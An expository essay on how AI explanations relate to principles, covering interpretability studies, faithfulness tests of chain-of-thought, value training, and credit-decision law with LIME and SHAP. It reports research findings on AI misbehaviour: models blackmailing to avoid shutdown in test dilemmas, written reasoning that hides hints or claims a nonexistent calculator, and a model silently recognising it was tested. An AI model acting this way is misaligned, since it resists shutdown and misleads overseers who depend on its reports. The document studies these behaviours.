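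The appropriate requirement depends on what the principle is for. To show that the network's answer to 60 + 80 is right for the right reason, it is enough to show that it uses a correct procedure. To trust a network with new kinds of problems, as a physicist would want to trust the orbit network, one needs evidence that it can apply the principle to them. Like a pupil who leaves Socrates' geometry lesson able to double only one square, the addition network cannot apply what it has learned to other kinds of problems.

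### Whose belief the principle justifies

A person who gets the answer 27 from the addition network but does not know how it works has no principle-based justification for believing that answer. She may have evidence that the network is reliable, but she cannot justify the answer from the sines and cosines inside it if she cannot interpret them. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, can explain why the procedure must give the right answer, so they can both derive the result from a principle and explain why the network produced it.

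These two explanations coincide only because the procedure is mathematically valid. As with MYCIN's rules, finding a principle in a network shows only that the network uses it. Someone still has to show that the principle is true and explains the facts. The network's success is only part of the evidence for that.

Checking the principle was easy for modular addition because mathematicians had known the trigonometry for centuries. If researchers recovered an unfamiliar law from a network trained on proteins, they would have to test it as they would a colleague's hypothesis. If it passed, they could publish it, and anyone who understood it could use it to justify a prediction without trusting the network. A user who only hears that experts have inspected the network and found it sound is still relying on testimony.

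The philosopher Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, arrives at a similar view by asking when scientists who learn a fact from a network also understand why it is true. He combines existing theories of understanding into a list of conditions modelled on justified true belief:

- The scientists must have an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the fact by way of something like a law, cause or mechanism and contains nothing irrelevant.
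- The explanation must be correct, or at least fit the important data.
- They must accept it.
- They must be able to use it, for example to infer what would happen if the circumstances were slightly different.
- They must be justified in accepting it.

One of Beisbart's examples is a set of 32 networks that Weyn and colleagues trained to forecast the weather using almost no meteorology. The forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. But meteorologists can understand tomorrow's storm through these networks only if the networks contain an explanation of it, and meteorologists usually do not know whether the networks do. The first condition for understanding therefore fails, and so do the later ones, because meteorologists cannot accept or use the explanation.

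This argument applies even when a network contains an explanation. The addition network contains one, but it didn't help the network's users until Nanda and colleagues found it. Beisbart also accepts that scientists can gain understanding from networks less directly, by using them to gather information for explanations that the scientists build themselves. He thinks much of the disagreement with more optimistic philosophers, such as Sullivan, comes from different uses of the phrase "provide understanding".

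### Fractured understanding

While Beisbart asks what people understand, Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, asks whether the networks themselves understand anything. His definition does not presuppose a human mind. A system has *systematic understanding* of some property of its subject if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable "bridge principles" connect this model to the subject, and the model supports reliable predictions of the property. A regularity counts as real if some description of it is shorter than a list of all the data and predicts better than chance. By this definition, a network can understand a good deal if it captures the structure of its examples compactly, but it understands nothing if it only memorises them.

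Freeborn argues that current networks often have systematic understanding, but that it falls short of the scientific ideal. The quantities they use do not match the natural variables of the subject, they do not explicitly reduce many facts to a few basic ones, and they unify the subject only weakly. Much of their skill consists of separate pieces that each work in a limited range of cases. He calls this the *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis* and offers it to explain why the same system can outperform people on a hard task and then fail at an easy one.

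The orbit network fits this description well. Freeborn's definition concerns one property at a time, so he could say that the network understands where planets will be but not the forces on them. Newton's law covers both, and a scientist would expect anyone who had grasped it to move easily from one to the other. The addition network is less fractured, because it handles every pair of numbers in the same way.

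Freeborn admits that his definition is thin and that meeting it may not be enough for the understanding that comes from knowing causes, so it is too weak to satisfy Plato or Aristotle. Even the low death rate of asthma patients in the pneumonia records would pass his test for a real regularity. His definition is more useful for describing how a network's abilities break down than for deciding whether principles justify its outputs.

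### How far this reaches in large models

The addition network has one layer and performs a task that mathematicians already understood completely. Researchers hoped to work up from such cases to a full account of large language models, but progress has been slow. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher who still supports this goal, describes how much work remains. A 2022 study of one simple behaviour in a small language model found a mechanism with more than two dozen major components, and the study left out many of the neurons. More recent work explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen smaller parts, but only in models trained to be simple inside. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of whether an explanation is complete. The essay's next target is a full account of a model like GPT-1, which dates from 2018.

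One critic replies in the comments that the goal is probably unattainable. To be certain of any answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes the answer wrong, and no one can keep that much detail in mind. The addition network was small enough that this wasn't a serious problem.

Two leading interpretability groups have changed their priorities. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of its models fully by breaking them into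 interpretable parts, but that has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting problems that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. Lindsey says this work has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, argues that the neurons of large models are much easier to interpret than most of the field believed. Researchers had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron to save space. The essay attributes this impression to weak tools, flawed designs of early networks and misread examples. It estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have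 two related jobs, with 2% to 4% still unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The essay calls its thesis a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

Replying on the forum LessWrong in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for models with unpublished designs, and recalls that the field set out to explain and predict what models do in unfamiliar situations.

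Even if every neuron had a clear label, the labels would not be principles. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to mentions of the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages. Knowing this helps researchers trace where an answer came from, but it doesn't explain anything about ships. The cosines in the addition network justified its answers only once Nanda and colleagues had shown how they combine and why the result must be the right sum.

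Partial knowledge of a network can still expose mistakes that its outputs don't reveal. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied language models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. The models did worse on tests of this information, as intended. But when Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons, they found that most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the information rather than removed it, so anyone relying on the test scores would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

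Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity directly into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model, one to describe in words the original model's activity at some point, and the other to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the words must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used this method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model's internal activity represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

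These descriptions are easy to read, but a second opaque network writes them. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions of the activity, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. Lindsey thinks such tools are useful for monitoring but not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against a misbehaving model.

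## Language models that give reasons for their answers

Chatbot users can get an explanation without research tools by asking for one. A language model that has suggested a diagnosis or worked out a sum will usually also state the medical fact or rule of arithmetic that supports its answer. MYCIN and XPLAIN answered "why?" by retrieving the rules or derivations they had used, whereas a language model produces its explanation in the same way as the rest of its text. The explanation may therefore be right about the subject but wrong about how the model reached the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks whether the steps a model writes down are the ones it took or whether it is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

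### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* in its online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread. They used a second network to break down the internal activity of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku into *features*. Each feature is a pattern of activity that tends to represent one thing, such as a number ending in 6. They then drew a graph of which features activated which others as the model produced an answer.

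Asked for 36 + 59, the model correctly answered 95. The graph showed two paths running in parallel:

1. *A rough path.* Features for numbers of about the right size activated a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That one activated a feature for sums near 92.
2. *A last-digit path.* Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

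The model then combined the two results. The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer.

This is a sound way to add. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is always closest to the right one.

The researchers next asked the model how it had got its answer. It wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), the method children learn at school. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. The model had added 6 and 9, as it said, but the graph showed no carrying, and the rough estimate had determined the tens digit instead.

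Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model acquired the two skills. It learned to explain sums by imitating training texts in which people describe carrying, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights in whatever way made its answers more accurate. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method the model uses to add.

The method is also more general than a list of remembered sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model read a table of astronomical measurements, in which one period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that the period would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began publication in 1960. To get the year, the model had to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one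 for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Explanations that match and explanations that don't

In another of the study's examples, the model's stated reason did match what happened inside it. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right of her abdomen and raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

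The question did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but the graph showed that features for the disease were active before the model answered. These features activated others for further symptoms of the disease. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts that the model had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

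The researchers were less sure about a similar case, a 45-year-old man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model recommended asking about chest pain and listed several dangerous heart conditions that could cause it. Features for one of them, acute coronary syndrome, had contributed to the answer, but the man's symptoms had only weakly activated those features. The researchers could not tell whether the model's recommendation depended on how well the question would distinguish between the possible diagnoses. A doctor who read only the two written rationales would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

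Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, *before* they answer. In the first of three examples that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it really did work out the square root of 64.

The other two examples involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation, although the researchers caution that their method can miss things. In the other, the user mentioned having worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model was about to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4, dividing it by 5, and gave the cosine as 0.8. The true value, in radians, is about 0.755, so the product is about 3.78.

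The researchers confirmed this by changing the number the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's steps changed to reach whatever number it was given, but in the square root problem, it always gave 8 as the root of 64.

### Testing written reasoning with hints

Tracing a single answer in this way takes a lot of expert work, so researchers more often test written reasoning from the outside. They slip a hint into a question and check whether the model mentions it. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, describes one version of the test:

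1. Ask the model questions without any hint, and keep those that it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Count the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. Work out in what share of these cases the written reasoning acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer.

Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions right and switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, its score is 25%. The other 800 questions don't count because the hint had no apparent effect on them. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions so that a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

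The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were a user's opinion, and others were information the model should not have used, such as an answer hidden in the grading code. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that the reasoning is complete. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model in training for using hints, it came to rely on them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

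Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

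These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the reasoning. In related work, Young applied three automatic methods of judging to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The wide gap between the best and worst models is therefore more trustworthy than any single figure. The study also does not cover the strongest models of late 2026 or any model whose weights are secret.

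What a reader learns also depends on which text they see. Reasoning models first write a long working text, which many products hide or shorten, and then a final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and searched both texts for mentions of it:

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Working text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
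| Working text omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The final answers mentioned the hint in about a third of the cases, while the working text mentioned it in almost nine out of ten. Young thinks that models recognise the influence of a hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation may be that models have learned to write final answers like textbook solutions, which don't mention hints. The search counted keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it changed the answer.

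### An argument and a report

A written explanation usually gives both an *argument* that the answer is right and a *report* of how the system arrived at it. The explanation of 36 + 59 gave a false report, but its argument was good, because anyone who follows the carrying method has a proof that the sum is 95, however the model added. As with XPLAIN's answers about digitalis, the argument can justify belief in the answer for anyone who understands it.

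Philosophers similarly distinguish *normative reasons*, which make a decision right, from *motivating reasons*, which are the considerations that moved the person who made it. The model gave a good normative reason for answering 95, but it misdescribed whatever corresponds to a motivating reason in a computer program.

In the hint experiments, the argument was usually bad too. When a hint points to a wrong answer, no sound argument for that answer exists, so a model that tries to justify it must include a false step or leave a gap. Readers who know the subject may find the flaw without being told about the hint, but other readers probably won't, and for them a mention of the hint would have been the most useful part of the explanation.

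Faithful reports matter more when an argument is not a proof. A medical explanation typically lists considerations that favour a diagnosis, and a clever writer could produce a plausible list for several different diagnoses. Such a list is good evidence only if its author would not have written an equally convincing one for a wrong diagnosis. In the cosine example, the model produced steps that led to whatever number the user had suggested. If it did the same with a doctor's first guess, it would give her reasons supporting that guess, and she might mistake them for an independent opinion.

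An unfaithful report can also mislead people about where a system will make mistakes. Someone who believed that the model carries digits would expect it to make errors on sums that involve carrying. A child who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, but can't make the same mistake with 31 + 42. A model that relies on a rough estimate could be off by ten on either sum.

Written reasoning can still be useful without being completely faithful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it can help people monitor a model as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour they are worried about. A bank can learn a lot from an employee's emails even though the employee does not write down every motive. But it would be unwise to treat the absence of anything suspicious as proof that nothing is wrong, because models in the hint tests often left out something that had changed their answer.

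### Experts who rationalise

People also give reasons they did not use. The reasons physicians gave Clancey for MYCIN's rules were probably not the steps they went through with patients. The Dreyfuses' ballistics expert cites marks on a bullet in court even if he recognised the gun at a glance. Juries and hospitals accept such explanations because other experts can check them. By the same standard, we should not reject a language model's reasons just because it did not use them to reach its answer.

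But an explanation is usually better evidence of competence when it comes from a person than when it comes from a language model. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out that people who can explain a task can usually also do it, predict how it will turn out and spot mistakes in it. A language model is more likely to have some of these abilities without the others. They cite an experiment in which Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the ABAB rhyme scheme. The model correctly explained that the first and third lines must rhyme. Then, when completing a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line in "soft". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they do not.

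Queloz and Beckmann don't claim that human understanding is perfectly unified. People who are sure they understand a familiar mechanism often discover large gaps when they have to explain it, but they can use the attempt to fill those gaps. A parent who half remembers Kepler's laws from school can use pen and paper to explain them to a child, correcting the explanation until it fits together. Stating a principle in this way changes what the parent can do afterwards.

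### Teaching a model the reasons

Developers want a model's stated principles to guide what it does. Anthropic trains its models using a document it calls Claude's constitution. According to Anthropic, the document explains the values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them, and is written mainly for Claude.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested whether learning such reasons changes a model's behaviour. The tests used fictional dilemmas in which an AI system can reach its goal by doing something wrong. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that the employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. The AI can blackmail him, and earlier Claude models sometimes did. In other dilemmas, the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

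Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22% of these tests. The researchers trained copies of it on different sets of examples and measured the size of each set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training examples | Tokens | Wrong actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI refuses to do wrong in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
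| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI behaves well in both 30-million-token sets. The main difference is that in the second set it gives ethical reasons for its behaviour, and this set reduced wrong actions far more.

The advice examples were the most efficient, although they resembled the tests least. In these examples, the user could get what they want by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI only gives advice. After drafting each piece of advice, Claude rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this rewriting, the trained model did the wrong thing 19% of the time, hardly better than with no training.

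A model could do well on these tests by learning only how to behave in similar situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice got the best overall score. They report a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than later models, which had not had this training.

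In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In similar experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later rounds of training.

A model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The researchers found that models that recalled the document better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. They take this as a sign that the models had absorbed some of its content. But the models had been trained on different amounts of text, so more training might have improved their recall and their behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

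These results support the old claim that principles help people extend what they know to new cases. The model trained only on refusals learned to refuse a little more often, while the model trained on ethical reasoning about other people's problems behaved better in situations that were not in its training.

It is harder to say whether the trained models act *from* a principle. The sets of examples differed in more than their reasons, because the rewriting probably improved the advice in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why their methods work, and they did not trace what happened inside the models. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add and to explain addition, but it does not use the explanation when it adds. A model could likewise learn to behave well and to write good ethical arguments without the arguments affecting its behaviour.

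The published responses show that knowing the relevant principle was not enough to make the model follow it. In one response from before the extra training, the model noted that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but decided to do it anyway because the stakes were high. In another, after training on advice, it considered five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles and accepted the shutdown.

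Researchers could test whether a model's written argument affects what it does by changing the argument partway through and seeing whether the model then acts differently. Young describes earlier experiments of this kind, in which Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes. How much this changed the answer depended on the task. Another useful test would be a dilemma in which the principle recommends an exception, such as the case of the six-year-old who needs tetracycline to survive, because a model that has only learned to refuse would get it wrong.

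### What language models know

Language models seem to fall far short of Plato's standards. They learn by imitating an enormous collection of other people's opinions, true and false, and nobody leads them through questions to see the answer for themselves, as Socrates does with the slave. A model that repeats what its training texts say is like the jurors in the *Theaetetus*, who owe their true belief to someone else.

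The study of 36 + 59 complicates this argument. The model got 95 by using a method it had developed during training, not by repeating what someone else had written, and the researchers could change its later sums by altering that method. It had picked up its explanation, however, from other people. Plato would still have a good reason to withhold the word "knowledge", because the account has to tie the belief down. The model had a true answer and a correct account of why it was true, but the two were unconnected.

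Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, apply the modern definition of knowledge as justified true belief to language models. They argue that the models lack belief, justification and any grasp of truth, and that saying that models know things is a category mistake. They propose the word *knowledgeS*, for simulated knowledge, to describe what the models have instead.

Krzanowski and Lipińska define belief as a mental state and hold that machines have no mental states, so the experiments can't settle whether a model has beliefs. Their claim about justification is easier to test. They say that a chain of thought outlines how a model formed its answer but doesn't show whether the answer is correct. The explanation of 36 + 59, which the model gave after its answer, showed why the answer was correct but misdescribed how the model had formed it. The chain of thought about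 the cosine showed neither how the model had formed its answer nor whether the answer was correct.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that a model's outputs can be justified in the reliabilist sense, but denies that the model has *reflective* justification, which requires access to good reasons for what one believes. The hint tests support the denial. If a model's explanations often leave out what changed its answer, they are not a dependable guide to its grounds. Hila also says that models only pass on information for which people have already worked out the reasons, but this does not fit the *Polymer* citation example, in which the model calculated the year.

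Hila mainly worries about the people who use these systems. If they accept reliable answers without trying to understand them, their own beliefs become less well justified, and over time whole professions may lose the habit of giving reasons. Explanations can help prevent this even when they are unfaithful. A student who just copies down the answer has only the model's reliability as a reason to believe that the sum is 95, but if she works through the carrying method, she has a reason of her own.

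Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have *tacit knowledge*, in the sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if the same internal cause explains its behaviour in all the cases that the rule covers. Davies himself thought that neural networks could not meet this condition. The feature for adding 6 and 9 seems to be a good example of tacit knowledge, because the model used it for plain sums, astronomical tables and citations. A model can tacitly know a rule without being able to state it, so this kind of knowledge would not satisfy Socrates, who expected people who know something to be able to explain it.

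Queloz and Beckmann also defend a kind of understanding that does not depend on explanation. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel reads the notes that earlier panels left, adds its own and goes home. Some notes are expert and others careless, and no juror grasps the whole case, but on the last day the jury has to deliver a single verdict. Queloz and Beckmann call this condition *polyphony* because many voices contribute to one answer.

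On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", internal machinery that reflects the parts of the subject that matter for the task. The model has to apply this machinery correctly, and the machinery has to control the output, but it can differ from case to case. Several crude methods can also add up to a sound one. For 36 + 59, the model combined a rough estimate with the last digit to get the exact answer, so a critic who found only the estimate might wrongly conclude that the model was guessing.

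Their condition about control helps explain the blackmail tests. The response in which the model identified the act as blackmail and went ahead suggests that it had the principle that blackmail is wrong, but that something else determined what it did. If so, training only needed to make that principle determine the model's actions. Behaviour alone can't confirm this, because a model without a sound mechanism for ethical reasoning could produce the same text.

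Queloz and Beckmann separate understanding a task from being able to explain it. By their definition, Claude 3.5 Haiku may understand how to add two-digit numbers even though it describes its method falsely. That makes the definition useful for its intended purpose, which is to guide people on when to trust a model's answers. But a patient who asks why she needs an operation wants an argument that she or her doctor can examine, and sound circuitry that nobody has put into words does not provide one.

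It is also hard to tell whether a large model meets Queloz and Beckmann's conditions. Most of their evidence comes from fairly small models, and they accept that nobody can fully map the largest ones. When it isn't possible to look inside a model, they suggest giving it unfamiliar problems and checking whether its answers change when they should and stay the same otherwise. The hint experiments are tests of this kind, since a user's mistaken opinion should not change the answer to a chemistry question.

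## Credit scores: a legal right to the principles applied

Unlike a prediction of a protein's shape, a credit score leads to a decision about a person, who may want reasons even if the lender is satisfied with the score's record. In 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled that such a person can demand an explanation of the principles that an automated system applied to her. These are not principles in Aristotle's sense, and it is not obvious how a company with an opaque system could state them.

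### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, because an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. Her case led to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which calls her CK.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from telling her any more. It had already sent her a score and told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at the score. The company still added nothing, but the City of Vienna, which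 was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then went to court again.

The score the company sent her indicated very good credit, but the operator had turned her down because an assessment by the same company indicated that she could not afford €10 a month. The explanation she received therefore seemed to describe a different calculation from the one that led to her rejection.

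The administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which it gave different people the same value, as it might for everyone in their thirties.

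The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this information European law guaranteed her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them, but does not define the phrase.

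### What the court required

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The word "principles" comes partly from the Polish version of the GDPR, which has a word for principles where the English has "logic". The Czech version has a word for procedure. EU laws are equally valid in every official language, so the court read the versions together.

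These principles describe how the program uses personal data. Domain principles would instead explain why some people repay their debts and others don't. If a company told CK that it takes off 20 points for each change of address in the past three years, it would be stating a principle it applied, even if nobody knew why people who move often are worse at repaying.

The court required an explanation because the GDPR allows people to challenge automated decisions and express their point of view, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for a decision. The court therefore held that a company can't satisfy the requirement just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also can't refuse on the ground that its system is too complicated to explain.

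Under the judgment, CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them. The press release isn't binding, but the addition fits the judgment, which requires the company to explain its procedure as well as the data it used.

The court also suggested that the Vienna court might accept a description of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the demand for the principles actually applied. Suppose the company told CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for two more years. That could be true and useful to her without revealing the rule the company applies to addresses or to anything else.

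If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This lets someone independent compare the explanation with the real calculation. CK might never see that calculation herself, in which case she would have to take the authority's word that the explanation is accurate. The Court of Justice found that Austria could not keep a law that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and it left the Vienna court to decide what CK should receive.

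### The law in December 2026

The GDPR right that CK relied on still applies. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a larger package of digital laws, but only the part about AI has passed, after legislators separated it and hurried it through, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In its summary *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the consultancy usd expects agreement on the rest in the first half of 2027.

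The GDPR right covers only decisions that a system makes without real human involvement. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person has the final say. Anyone whom such a decision significantly harms can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act classes assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

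artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's start date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed most of the obligations for listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed sections, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date did not change. On paper, then, the right already exists.

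It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed sections. The amended Act also exempts most systems that were on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly. A lender could therefore argue that the right doesn't yet cover its scoring system. Until a court settles this, someone who is refused a loan has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

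American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. It can't say only that her score was too low. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, whether a person or a program made the decision. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. If the age of her car was a main reason for the refusal, the lender must say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

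Picking out the main reasons can be difficult even with a simple scorecard. The commentary allows lenders to compare an applicant with all other applicants or with those who only just passed, and the two methods can give different answers that are both correct. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for payment history. If applicants in general average 45 and 50, she falls furthest below average on income, by 25 points. If those who only just passed average 35 and 60, she falls furthest below their average on payment history, by 30 points.

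### How LIME and SHAP find reasons

A lender with a scorecard can look up the points, but a neural network has no such list, so a lender that uses one needs another program to produce the reasons. Two of the leading programs, LIME and SHAP, give post hoc explanations, meaning that they use a simpler model to construct an explanation after the output.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a man called Steve whom a lender has turned down. To explain the refusal, LIME would:

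1. make many copies of Steve's application, each with small random changes;
2. run the opaque model on every copy;
3. find a simple formula that adds up weighted factors and roughly matches the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to Steve's real application;
4. report the factors with the largest weights.

If debt has a large negative weight in the formula, the lender tells Steve that his debt was a main reason. The formula is only meant to work for applications like his, so another applicant, Stacey, would get a formula with different weights. Babic and colleagues compare this to a straight line that touches a curve, which can match the curve closely at one point but not everywhere.

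SHAP uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the result of a joint effort among its contributors. It can be used to split a taxi fare fairly between friends, or to work out how much an applicant's debt and address each contributed to a low credit score.

Suppose that a typical applicant scores 600, the pass mark is 550 and Steve scores 500. He differs from the typical applicant in only two ways, which are that he has a lot of debt and has recently moved. SHAP needs the model's score for each combination:

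| Debt | Address | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 600 |
| Steve's | Typical | 600 |
| Typical | Steve's | 580 |
| Steve's | Steve's | 500 |

SHAP starts with the typical applicant, changes one factor at a time to match Steve and records how much the score drops. The drop depends on the order, so it averages over all the possible orders:

- *Debt.* Changing debt first lowers the score by 0 (from 600 to 600). Changing it second lowers the score by 80 (from 580 to 500). The average is 40.
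- *Address.* Changing the address first lowers the score by 20, and changing it second lowers the score by 100. The average is 60.

The two averages add up to 100, the whole gap between Steve and the typical applicant. Ten factors would have 3,628,800 possible orders, so SHAP usually estimates the averages.

### Why an imitation can miss the rule

Steve now learns that his recent move lowered his score by 60 points and his debt lowered it by 40. Paying off the debt would raise his score to 580, and he would get the loan. But he would naturally conclude from these figures that it would raise his score only to 540, which is still too low.

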